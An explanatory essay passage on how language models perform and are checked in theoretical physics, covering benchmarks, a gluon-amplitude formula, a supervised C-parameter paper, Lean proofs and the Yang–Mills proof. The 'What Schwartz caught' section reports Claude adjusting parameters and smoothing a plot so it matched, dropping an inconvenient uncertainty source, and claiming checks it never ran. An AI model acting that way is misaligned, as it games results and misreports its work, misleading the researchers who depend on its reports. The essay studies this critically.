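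The checking was again one-sided, since only disagreements with the model prompted a second look. If an expert and the model had made the same mistake, the score would not show it. Shared mistakes should be rare when the answer is a string of digits, unless both relied on the same faulty paper.

A model's disagreement with experts is good evidence of a human error only if somebody competent has checked it. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a widely shared post whose author used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the alleged errors in papers Torrey knew. One was a paper's claim that galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, and the model's "correct" version relied heavily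 on a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid using alone. Durrett concludes that the model was wrong about many of the 872 errors.

The two results are compatible. In TheoPhysEval, each problem had one numerical answer, and the contributors could recheck their calculations to find out who was right. A claim that simulations match observations has no such answer, because whether it is fair depends on how good a match the field expects and which measurements it trusts.

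### Formulas for the wrong number of dimensions

The weaker agents made some mistakes that an expert would have spotted quickly. One TheoPhysEval problem concerns a black hole in a universe with four dimensions, including time. It asks for the Page time, when the entropy of the black hole's radiation stops growing. A paper co-written by Raju solves a similar problem in five dimensions. A human expert would find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically, which took Raju about a day.

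With web access, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without changing them. The number of dimensions affects even simple laws. For example, gravity weakens with the square of the distance in our four dimensions, but would weaken with the cube in five because it would have one more direction to spread in. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek made a different mistake on this problem, calculating the lengths of curves when they needed the areas of surfaces.

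Claude Opus 5.5 made a subtler error of the same kind. In a problem about particles in a swirling fluid, it took the particles' starting conditions from a related paper, even though the prompt specified different ones. It solved the problem when it had no web access. Access to the literature usually helps, but it also exposes a model to more similar results that don't quite apply to the problem.

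GPT-6 Astra's errors were of another sort. Without web access, it wrongly rejected two problems as impossible to solve.

### The curve that nobody could explain

No agent solved one of the classical physics problems, with or without web access. It gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The equation may have at most five terms, no derivative above the first, and round numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 as coefficients. The contributor had used

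f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550.

The term f(t − 1) makes the rate of change depend on the value one unit of time earlier, just as a shower's temperature depends on where we set the tap a few seconds ago. D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, operations partway between leaving a function alone and differentiating it. Their values depend on the whole curve since the start. Chandra and colleagues admit that calling this a "differential equation" stretches the term.

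The starting conditions also hide part of the equation. Because f is −1.1 before time zero, 500 f(t − 1) equals −550 for the first unit of time and cancels the 550 at the end of the equation. That part of the curve therefore gives no evidence of either term.

The task resembles BACON's search for Kepler's law, but with a much larger set of possible formulas. As with the rival to Kepler's law, other equations could fit the curve, and the graders would have accepted any that looked right. In a separate chat, GPT-6 Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it did not find the numbers. Chandra and colleagues defend the problem as realistic because researchers sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions to explain their data. That is fair, but an equation made up in secret is harder to find than most laws of nature. Physicists can approach those laws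 through symmetry, units and further experiments, while the agents had only a picture of the curve.

### What a final answer leaves out

A test that marks only the final answer can't show whether a solver reached it by sound reasoning. Suppose the exploding shell throws its halves forwards and backwards at 15 metres per second, instead of up and down. Both halves then fall for 2 seconds and land 70 metres and 10 metres further on, an average of 40 metres. A model that never considers when the halves land would get this version right and receive the same mark as one that had checked. Telling the two apart would require a different question or a reading of the full solution. Chandra and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra often gets the intermediate physics right too, but they did not score it.

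The format also discourages solvers from rejecting bad questions. One PRISM-Physics item asks how long an electron took to travel from a source to a detector, offering 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives neither the distance nor the speed. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered that the information was insufficient, and the grader marked it wrong because the reference answer was 33. Ansari and colleagues warn that training models to score well on such items may reinforce wrong behaviour. Models can also reject sound questions, as GPT-6 Astra did twice, so a good test would include some impossible questions and give credit for recognising them.

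Much of a physicist's work comes before there is a question to answer. Sous gives the example of the fractional quantum Hall effect, an unexpected pattern in how electrons in a thin layer conduct electricity in a strong magnetic field. No computer could directly calculate the behaviour of the vast number of interacting electrons, so in 1983 Robert Laughlin guessed a formula for their collective state, with the right symmetry and the right behaviour in limiting cases. He later shared a Nobel Prize for it. Once somebody has written down Laughlin's formula, researchers can test whether a model can derive its consequences. Both the Yale team and Chandra and colleagues found current agents much weaker at problems that nobody has yet put into such a form.

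A correct answer also does not show that the physics fits the world. One TheoPhysEval problem describes a fluid flowing over a flat plate and asks for the size of the first disturbances that form just above the plate. The expected method is to solve the equations of fluid flow numerically and take the size from the solution. An agent that gets the reference answer has therefore solved the equations correctly, which is verification in Roache's sense. Finding out whether the flow over a real plate behaves the same way would require an experiment, such as a wind tunnel test.

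## Language models doing research under a physicist's supervision

When a language model returns a new result, the physicist who asked for it has no known answer to compare it with and must decide whether to believe it. Some results are much easier to test than others, as two projects from the winter of 2025–26 show. In one, a model guessed a short formula that anyone can test with pencil and paper. In the other, a model wrote an entire paper, and the physicist supervising it needed about a week to get the results right.

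### Gluons that should not have interacted

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict what happens when they collide, physicists calculate a number for each possible outcome, called a scattering amplitude, whose squared size gives the probability of that outcome. The standard method is to add up all the Feynman diagrams for the process. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles, but the formula for the total is often surprisingly short. In 1986 Parke and Taylor found a one-term formula for a family of gluon amplitudes that holds for any number of gluons.

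Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending on how it spins relative to its direction of motion. Parke and Taylor's formula covers two minus gluons and any number of plus ones. If only one gluon is minus, textbook arguments give an amplitude of zero when counting only diagrams without closed loops ("tree level").

The argument relies on counting. Every gluon has a polarisation vector, which describes its spin, and a diagram's value comes from multiplying these vectors with each other or with the gluons' momenta. Part of the description of the polarisations is arbitrary, and physicists can choose it so that every product of two polarisations is zero. A nonzero term would then need a separate momentum for each of the n polarisations, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta, so every diagram is zero.

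In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found the condition that this argument leaves out. The convenient choice involves dividing by a quantity that depends on the alignment of two gluons, and that quantity is zero when the gluons line up in a way they call half-collinear. In ordinary spacetime, half-collinear gluons would all travel in the same direction. For them to travel in different directions, their momenta must be complex numbers or spacetime must have two dimensions of time and two of space, so no collider can test the result directly.

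The physicists suspected that the amplitude was not zero, defined the special case, and supplied a step-by-step rule for calculating it. They worked out the answers by hand for up to six gluons, where the formula already had 32 terms. An earlier version of ChatGPT had failed to simplify their expressions, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, then took the problem to OpenAI, where his former student Alex Lupsasca worked. He chose this problem because the team had failed to solve it but understood it well enough to state it clearly.

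### From six gluons to any number

In the half-collinear case, two numbers describe each gluon, and a negative first number can mark an incoming one. For gluon i with numbers (a, b) and gluon j with numbers (c, d), let s_ij be the sign of bc − ad, either +1 or −1. Once the physicists had divided out some standard factors, the amplitude for four gluons was

½ (s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄).

GPT-5.2 Pro simplified this and the longer expressions for a region in which one gluon comes in and all the others go out. For four gluons, it found the product

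¼ (s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁).

We can test this directly. The four pairs must add up to (0, 0), because momentum is conserved.

| Gluon 1 | Gluon 2 | Gluon 3 | Gluon 4 | Original formula | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −4) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (−3, −4) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (−3, −4) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (2, −1) | (−3, 2) | −1 | 0 |

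The formulas agree in the first three rows. The last row lies outside the region because no straight line through the origin separates gluon 1 from the other three, and the product is wrong there.

The model then found a pattern in the products for three, four, five and six gluons, and proposed that it continues for any number. In the general formula, the amplitude for n gluons is a product of n − 2 factors of the form ½(s + s′), so it is always −1, 0 or 1. Many other formulas would match the first four cases, just as Heeffer's rival to Kepler's law fit BACON's data for three planets, but this one could be proved.

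OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists' rule splits the list of gluons into consecutive groups in every possible way and adds up the contributions. The proof shows that any group of two or more outgoing gluons contributes nothing, so only the split into single gluons remains.

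The proof compares average slopes, where an outgoing gluon's slope is its second number divided by its first. A group's contribution is a product with one factor for each place where we can cut the group in two. A factor is zero if the average slope changes from one side of the cut to the other in the same direction as the slopes of the two gluons next to the cut. For example, if the slopes are 1, 3 and 2 and we cut after the first gluon, the neighbouring slopes rise from 1 to 3 and the average rises from 1 to 2.5, so the product is zero. There is always such a cut, because if we multiply the two changes at each cut and add the results with suitable weights, we get the variance of the slopes. The variance is positive, so at least one cut must have both changes in the same direction. The weights are positive only because all the gluons in the group are outgoing, so the proof depends on the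 restriction to this region.

The formula also had to pass physical checks. By Weinberg's soft theorem, as a gluon's energy shrinks to zero, the amplitude must become the amplitude for the remaining gluons times a known factor. The formula does this when the last gluon's energy goes to zero, because the last factor in the product is the known one and the rest is the formula for n − 1 gluons. Another check compares the amplitudes for different orders of the gluons. For four gluons, the amplitudes for the orders 1234, 1342 and 1423 must add up to zero. They do, because swapping two gluons flips the sign of s, so the six terms cancel in pairs.

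The team spent a week checking the work by hand and writing it up. Other physicists have since derived the same amplitudes with their own methods. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) matches the results in a broader class of theories, and *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (2026) recovers part of the amplitude from a calculation in curved spacetime.

### A paper in two weeks

Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, wanted to know whether a public model could carry out a whole research project. *Vibe Physics*, his essay published by Anthropic, describes how, in the last two weeks of December 2025, he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 as he would a second-year graduate student. He deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

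When an electron and a positron annihilate, particles spray out, and a number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the spray. It is 0 if all the particles fly apart along one line and 1 if they spread evenly in all directions. Three numbers that add up to 1 describe how the momentum is shared among three perpendicular directions, and C is three times the sum of their pairwise products. If the spray is flat, one of the numbers is zero and the product of the other two is at most ¼, so C is at most 0.75.

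Three particles always fly apart in a plane, so the simplest calculation gives a curve that drops suddenly to zero at C = 0.75. Values above 0.75 require at least four particles. The next correction includes them, but it contains the square of the logarithm of c, where c = (8/3)(C − 0.75). The squared logarithm is about 13 at C = 0.76 and 35 at 0.751, and it grows without limit as C approaches 0.75. Physicists fix this by resummation, which adds up the largest terms of this kind from every order of approximation. This gives a smooth curve, which Schwartz wanted Claude to derive.

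He first gave the leading models the whole task in a single prompt, and all of them failed. He then limited himself to typing instructions. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by GPT or Gemini. Claude, GPT and Gemini drew up a plan with 102 tasks, and Claude worked through it, saving a summary of each task to a file it could look up later.

By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and produced a 20-page draft. It had also compiled an old simulation program, EVENT2, and compared its output with the theory. Schwartz found it quick and tireless at algebra, coding and reading the literature, though it made small errors such as wrong factors of two. The project ran to more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student.

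### What Schwartz caught

The draft looked professional, and the curves matched the simulation. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the mistakes. One plot had an uncertainty band that looked just as an expert would hope, but Claude had left out a standard source of uncertainty because it made the band too wide, and had smoothed the curve to make it look better.

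The most serious error was in the factorisation formula, on which everything else depended. This formula splits the calculation into separate parts, such as one for each jet of particles and one for the low-energy radiation between the jets. Claude had taken the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he spent hours confirming that it was wrong. He then told Claude which part was wrong and that it had to derive a new function from first principles, which Claude did.

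Another error was the draft's claim, made without a derivation, that a low-energy gluon raises C in proportion to its energy. Schwartz thought the set-up looked wrong and asked Claude to start again, and Claude found that only motion out of the plane of the three jets counts. A gluon with 1% of the total energy raises C by about 0.015 if it leaves at right angles to the plane, and hardly at all if it stays in the plane. The limit on flat sprays is a quick check for this mistake, since a gluon that stays in the plane cannot push C past 0.75.

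Claude did not check its own work reliably. It reported checks it had not made, and when Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas reduced to known results, it produced documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. It often stopped after finding one error, so he had to keep asking until it found no more. Having GPT and Gemini check the calculations helped, and GPT solved the hardest integral, but Schwartz also found places where all three models had missed the same terms.

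The field's standard tests worked best, and each one revealed errors. One such test checks that a prediction does not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that physicists introduce during the calculation. Claude did not know which tests to apply, but when Schwartz named one, it could carry it out in about five minutes.

*Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026) still contains at least one error. Its second formula for C adds up a contribution from each pair of particles and multiplies the total by 3/2, but the multiplier should be 3. For three equal momenta at 120° to each other, the formula gives 0.375, half the correct value of 0.75 that the paper derives elsewhere. The paper's formula for three particles is right, so the error does not seem to have spread.

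### Exact tests and plausible curves

The gluon formula has no adjustable parameters and gives −1, 0 or 1 for any set of gluons, so one disagreement with the recursion would refute it. The C-parameter paper ends in a curve whose uncertainty is 15–20% near the edge and whose shape depends partly on settings the physicist chooses. A wrong calculation can produce a convincing curve. Schwartz says the final plot, which he checked, looks similar to the one Claude had doctored.

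The projects also differed in size. OpenAI's models had to find and prove one formula, while Claude had to complete a long chain of tasks in which an early mistake affected everything after it. Parts of Schwartz's problem also had exact tests, but someone had to know about them and insist on them.

Neither project included a measurement. EVENT2 calculates its results from the same theory of the strong force, so agreement with it verifies the calculation. Experimental data near C = 0.75 are sparse, though Schwartz reports that a follow-up project is comparing the prediction with experiment.

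### Later calculations

Physicists have since used models on other problems whose answers can be checked exactly. Cosmic strings are hypothetical threads of energy that may have formed in the early universe, and a loop of one would give off gravitational waves. Calculating the strength of these waves requires a difficult integral that depends on an angle describing the loop. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 Pro solved the integral for one case but left the general case unsolved. Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, then found exact solutions for any angle. They combined Gemini Deep Think with a systematic search through possible approaches and automatic numerical feedback. A computer can estimate the integral directly, so this feedback quickly exposes wrong formulas.

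In August 2026 the science writer and former physicist Matt von Hippel dismissed the AI results so far in particle scattering as "student-level" in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026). He named a harder target, calculating the six-particle amplitude to nine loops in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Each loop adds a more accurate correction that is much harder to calculate, and people had reached eight in 2023. Anthropic researchers gave Claude Fable 5.1 the problem in one prompt and afterwards asked only for progress reports. Claude finished within days, according to 张 (2026) in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. It used two independent methods, which agreed on more than 100,000 coefficients. The whole calculation cost a few thousand dollars. Lance Dixon, who had led the eight-loop work, independently confirmed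 the result.

Von Hippel, whom Anthropic paid to write about the result, points out in *It Got to My Field* (2026) that several papers had already worked out a clear recipe for the problem. Another group obtained most of the answer at about the same time with much less help from AI. The result therefore shows that a model can follow a long recipe without losing track of the steps, which Claude Opus 4.5 could not do for Schwartz nine months earlier.

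Newer models still repeat some of the errors in Schwartz's case. Lundstrum (2026), in *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, used Claude Opus and Fable for three calculations that link computer simulations of the strong force to formulas for particle decay. The models made few algebra mistakes. Most of their errors came from wrong assumptions where the instructions were too loose, such as treating spacetime as having four dimensions in some steps and a variable number in others. Claude also kept writing its own code for operations that trusted programs already performed. Schwartz had likewise complained that Claude drifted back to textbook conventions.

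Lundstrum does not report doctored plots or invented checks. That may be because the models have improved, or because the project gave them fewer opportunities for either. Lundstrum broke the work into small pieces with separately testable outputs, then tested the whole. One test was to leave a symbol, ξ, in the calculation to represent an arbitrary choice in how physicists describe gluons. The choice cannot affect the physics, so ξ has to cancel, much as the pendulum's period cannot depend on whether we measure mass in kilograms or pounds. In the first calculation, each of these overall tests exposed a problem. Once Lundstrum had fixed the problems, the answer matched that of a collaborator who had not used Claude the first time they compared results.

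### How much to check

Schwartz concluded in December 2025 that he had to check every step himself. Lundstrum checks the result of each piece without reading most of the code, although the user still has to know the problem well enough to choose the tests. Von Hippel had not seen the logs of the nine-loop calculation but was not worried, partly because Anthropic had used a public model and other scientists would soon expose any exaggeration.

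These positions are closer than they sound because they concern different problems. A calculation needs little reading when two independent methods give the same hundred thousand coefficients, but a new approximation with no second method to check it against needs a great deal. The checking work also grows as the models get faster. When Guevara and colleagues extended their result from gluons to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, GPT-5.2 Pro produced the main construction and a first draft. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that checking and writing up took most of the time.

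Models now also check physicists' work. Kagan-Kans reports that Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, one of the contributors who gave TheoPhysEval a wrong answer, now puts one of his old papers a day through GPT-6 Astra, and that the model finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. Karch still has to judge each comment, because not every comment identifies a real error, as Durrett found with the astrophysics papers. *New analytic constraints for the soft anomalous dimension bootstrap at three loops* (2026) also credits models from OpenAI and Anthropic with checking calculations, while its human authors keep full responsibility for the content.

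### Learning to judge

Schwartz recognised that the factorisation formula was wrong after years of similar calculations, including earlier papers on the same kind of edge in two related quantities. A student who had never done one might have accepted it. One concern is that models are taking over the work that teaches physicists to notice such errors. Anthropic (2026) summarises an essay that calls entry-level work a "sandbox" where researchers develop the intuition to direct and check AI. The essay proposes redefining the scientist as an "architect of verification", who designs tests instead of carrying out every calculation.

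That proposal does not explain how anyone would learn to design the tests. Schwartz estimates that a student might need two weeks for a standard check that Claude does in five minutes. Those two weeks add nothing to the paper, but they may be when the student learns what the check is for. Schwartz acknowledges that graduate students learn largely through such grunt work, although he was glad to hand it over to Claude.

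He advises learning the models' strengths and weaknesses and considering experimental physics, where people still have to tighten bolts and align lasers. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in March 2026, he showed a slide predicting that AI would keep getting better at physics and that people would not (Chua 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*). Strominger is more hopeful and expects AI to let physicists do more, provided they retool.

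Students could also do part of the calculation themselves. Lundstrum worked out several of the algebraic reductions by hand and required the agent to reproduce them before it went on to the rest. Guevara and colleagues had their own answers for up to six gluons before any model proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A student who does the first few cases by hand gets some practice and a test for the model. But the error in Schwartz's factorisation formula was in the choice of physical picture, and a student would need a different kind of practice to learn to spot such errors.

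## Checking physics by machine in Lean

Schwartz needed hours to confirm that one formula in Claude's draft was wrong, and he found terms that three language models had all missed. A proof assistant instead tests every step of a derivation against fixed logical rules, whether a physicist or a language model wrote it. Mathematicians have used such programs for decades. Physicists have begun to use one of them, Lean, to formalize their own results, rewriting them in a language the program can check.

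### How Lean checks a proof

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) introduces Lean with a small theorem stating that the kinetic energy of a particle is never negative.

Everything in Lean has a type, which records what kind of thing it is. A mass, for example, has the type "real number". Lean also treats statements as types, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean only has to check that every piece has the right type, much as a payroll program rejects a name entered in the salary field.

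Krippendorf and colleagues define a particle as a real-valued mass, a real-valued velocity along a line, and a proof that the mass is greater than zero. Lean will not accept a particle without that proof. They define kinetic energy as ½mv² and prove the theorem with three commands.

1. `unfold` replaces "kinetic energy" with its definition, so the goal becomes 0 ≤ ½mv².
2. `have` takes the proof that m is positive out of the particle's package.
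3. `positivity` combines the facts. Both ½ and m are positive, and the square of a real number is never negative, so the product is not negative.

The commands assemble a proof, and a separate part of Lean called the kernel checks it. If we left the condition on the mass out of the package, the theorem would be false, because a mass of −2 and a velocity of 3 would give −9. No series of commands could then prove it.

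Since the kernel checks the finished proof, an AI system can look for one by trial and error, but the check has some loopholes. An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, which *Lean-Quantum* (2026), a paper on formalizing quantum information, describes as a way to accept a statement temporarily. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The kernel is also a program that can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a post-mortem of a bug that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false statement.

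According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, Lean code is an important signal, but if an AI wrote it, readers need to run some tests first. The post discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released a month earlier, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without code contained a sign error. Krippendorf and colleagues list what a reader should confirm: the proof compiles, it has no placeholders, it uses only accepted axioms, and it proves the intended statement. Software can check all but the last. A second checking program can guard against bugs in the first.

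### A true theorem about the wrong particle

Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions about any formalized piece of physics:

- Does the proof establish the formal statement?
- Does the formal statement express the intended physics?
- Do the assumptions suit the system?

Lean answers only the first, which is verification. The other two belong to validation, and people have to answer them.

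If someone forgets the ½ and defines kinetic energy as mv², the same three commands still work and Lean accepts the theorem. The proof is valid, but the formal statement is no longer about kinetic energy.

The assumptions can also be unsuitable when the definition is exactly what its author intended. For a particle moving at 0.8 of the speed of light, c, the formula ½mv² gives 0.32 mc². Relativity gives

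(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) mc² = (1/0.6 − 1) mc² = 0.67 mc²,

about twice as much. The theorem is still true, since 0.32 mc² is not negative, but it describes a particle that does not exist. The package allows any real number as a velocity, so the theorem also covers a particle moving at twice the speed of light.

If we put the relativistic formula into the definition instead, Lean becomes more useful. Its mathematical library gives every expression a value, and by convention the square root of a negative number and anything divided by 0 both equal 0. At twice the speed of light, the formula therefore gives (0 − 1) mc², or −mc². The theorem is now false for some particles we have allowed, so we can't prove it without adding the condition that the speed is below c. Textbooks often leave out such conditions, as they do with the photoelectric equation that misled Redish and Kuo's students.

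### A potential with no lowest point

The first serious error that formalization exposed in a physics paper, as far as Tooby-Smith knows, was also a missing condition. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, contains a Higgs field that gives other particles their mass. The two-Higgs-doublet model extends it with a second such field. The model's potential gives the energy for every combination of values the two fields can take. This potential has to be stable, meaning that it never goes below some fixed level, because otherwise the fields could release energy for ever.

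A widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel gave a test for stability. If we picture the potential as a landscape and walk away from the origin in a straight line, the height at distance r is J₂r + J₄r², where J₂ and J₄ depend on the direction. If J₄ is positive, the squared term eventually dominates and the path turns upwards. If J₄ is zero, the path stays level or rises as long as J₂ is not negative. The test requires one of these two conditions to hold in every direction, so that no straight path goes down for ever.

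This test is not sufficient. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) gives a potential that passes it but has no lowest level. Some of the potential's directions can be labelled by an angle φ, with J₂ = −sin φ and J₄ = (1 − cos φ)². For small positive φ, the lowest value along each direction is −J₂²/(4J₄), which falls without limit as φ approaches 0.

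| Angle φ | J₂ | J₄ | Lowest point on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | −1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 10° | −0.174 | 0.00023 | −33 |
| 1° | −0.0175 | 0.000000023 | −3,283 |
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every path has a lowest point, including the one at 0°, which is flat. But as the angle shrinks towards zero, the lowest points get deeper without limit. Stability requires a single lower bound for the whole landscape, whereas the test guarantees only a separate lower bound for each path. On paper, it is easy to assume that the second condition implies the first. In Lean, the two are different statements, and an author has to prove the implication.

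Failing to find such a proof would not have shown that the 2006 theorem was false, so Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that the potential in the example is unstable yet passes the test. Tooby-Smith also proved a corrected criterion, which requires a single number to limit the depth in all directions.

The error probably has little practical effect. It affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the part of the potential that dominates at large distances, where the 2006 results hold. Tooby-Smith is more worried about how many other papers would fail the same check. The 2006 paper was one of the first research papers that anyone tried to formalize, and he chose it because it was mathematical and seemed unlikely to contain an error. One early error is little evidence of how common errors are in physics, but it did not come from a search for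 weak papers.

### A true lemma with a broken proof

The generalized quantum Stein's lemma had the opposite problem, a correct result with a flawed proof. The original lemma, from statistics, can be illustrated with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 75% of the time. If we want to recognize the biased coin with a fixed reliability, such as 95%, then the more often we toss, the less likely we are to mistake a fair coin for the biased one. Stein's lemma says that this chance shrinks at a rate given by the relative entropy, which is 0.19 bits per toss here, so the chance halves about every five tosses.

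In the quantum version, we receive many copies of a system, such as a pair of particles, and have to decide whether they are in one particular state or in any state from some large set. That set might be all the states without entanglement, the quantum link that lets two particles show correlations no ordinary objects could. Unlike separate coin tosses, the copies may be correlated with one another, which makes the rate much harder to prove. Physicists wanted the lemma because it supports a counterpart of the second law of thermodynamics for resources such as entanglement.

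People found the gap in the original proof without using Lean. Hayashi and Yamasaki (2024), in *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma*, then built a corrected proof that reuses the sound parts of the old one. They point out that this was lucky, because a gap can be impossible to get round.

In *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) translated the corrected proof. They had to fix minor imprecisions in it and sharpen the definition of a quantum resource theory. Checking the new proof in Lean made it unlikely to have a gap like the one readers missed in the old proof.

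### Physlib and the work AI does badly

Tooby-Smith's Higgs results are now part of Physlib, an open library of physics in Lean. It is modelled on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which in September 2026 held 289,120 theorems and 137,019 definitions from 772 contributors. Physlib combines an earlier project by Tooby-Smith with the quantum library that Meiburg and colleagues used. It includes basic electromagnetism and parts of string theory and quantum field theory.

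Physlib's contributors choose a starting point, as physicists do in their papers, and prove what follows from it, rather than trying to derive all of physics from a few axioms. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend writing physical assumptions as conditions of a theorem ("if the mass is positive, then ...") and not as new axioms of Lean. If two people add contradictory axioms, Lean can prove any statement, including 0 = 1, but theorems with incompatible conditions can be in the same library without causing this problem.

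AI has sped up this work, but unevenly. Once somebody has written a correct formal statement, a language model can try proofs until one compiles, which leaves little doubt that the result is correct. Models are less reliable at writing the statements and definitions, because no program can test whether a definition means what its author intended. A model may define a narrower object than the textbook's, or add an assumption that makes the proof easier. It also tends to re-prove results already in the library.

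Krippendorf and colleagues warn about theorems that have impressive names and almost no content. For example, a model could define force as mass times acceleration and then "prove" Newton's second law in one step by unfolding the definition. Lean would accept the proof, and someone browsing a list of theorems might mistake it for a derivation.

One remedy is to test each definition with further theorems that should be true if the definition is right. A constant force F that pushes a particle of mass m from rest over a distance d should give it a kinetic energy of Fd. Newtonian mechanics gives v² = 2Fd/m, so ½mv² passes this test and mv² fails it by a factor of two. Models are good at producing such tests. This test assumes Newtonian mechanics, so it cannot reveal that ½mv² is wrong near the speed of light, and someone has to think of testing the definition at those speeds.

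The other remedy is for a person to read the definitions, which is harder when models write so much. In September 2026 Anthropic released a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Physlib now has a separate area, PhyslibAlpha, for code that gets lighter review, so that people can tell which code has been read carefully. Krippendorf and colleagues have a stake in the subject, since Tooby-Smith started Physlib and Sarra works for a company that develops formalization tools. Their admissions about the weak points are therefore more convincing than their forecasts.

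### The Yang–Mills proof

In the autumn of 2026, a public dispute arose over whether a formal statement expressed the intended physics. In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes every force except gravity. The gluons of the strong force obey one version of it. Physicists calculate with the theory very successfully, but they use approximations, and nobody had proved that a consistent exact theory existed behind them.

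One standard approximation replaces space and time with a grid of points. Roughly speaking, the theory exists if the results converge as the grid gets finer and the limit satisfies the axioms that mathematicians require of a quantum field theory. Proving this is the first part of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other part is proving the mass gap. Gluons have no mass, but the particles they combine to form should all have at least some minimum mass.

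OpenAI's model wrote a proof of existence in ordinary mathematical language on 9 September. It followed on 18 September with a proof for quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of the strong force, which adds quarks to the gluons. Formal versions were ready on 16 October, according to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026). The company announced the results ten days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, calling the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asking outside experts to organize the checking. David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, chaired the five-member physics committee.

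According to its second statement, on 3 November, the committee was comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones (Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). It did not need to check the logic of the proof. On 10 November it released the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reported that part of the proof was still missing from that release.

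On 25 November Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI had offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

A simpler case shows how a theorem about existence can be too weak. Michael Douglas, a member of the committee, had earlier helped to formalize a field theory in which particles never interact, and proved that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. This theory is therefore enough to prove that some theory satisfies those axioms. A formal statement that Yang–Mills theory exists must also include a condition that only Yang–Mills theory satisfies. Similarly, proving that a quantity is never negative doesn't identify it as kinetic energy, because a quantity that is always zero also meets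 that condition.

OpenAI's model proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, and five experts agree that the theorem is about the right theory. The experts also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. They released the remaining material, including the proofs they had not yet assessed, on the same day.

### Why some physicists shrugged

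Critics said that OpenAI had exaggerated by presenting this as half of a Millennium problem. According to 虎嗅's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, some of them argue that the proof shows only "weak existence", which they say the official description of the problem rules out. The term usually refers to showing that a series of approximations has a limit without showing that the limit is unique. If they are right, the result is still a theorem about Yang–Mills theory, but it does not meet the prize's requirements even for the first step.

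Others doubted that the proof mattered much to physics. Particle colliders had confirmed the theory's predictions decades earlier, so physicists already trusted it, and one of them described the proof as tidying up for the extremely mathematical. In his blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), Matt von Hippel agrees that the lack of a proof rarely hindered physicists, because they had well-tested approximations and simulations. He thinks the proof could help in a controversial corner case, where sceptics might not accept an approximation and physicists previously had no exact theory to appeal to.

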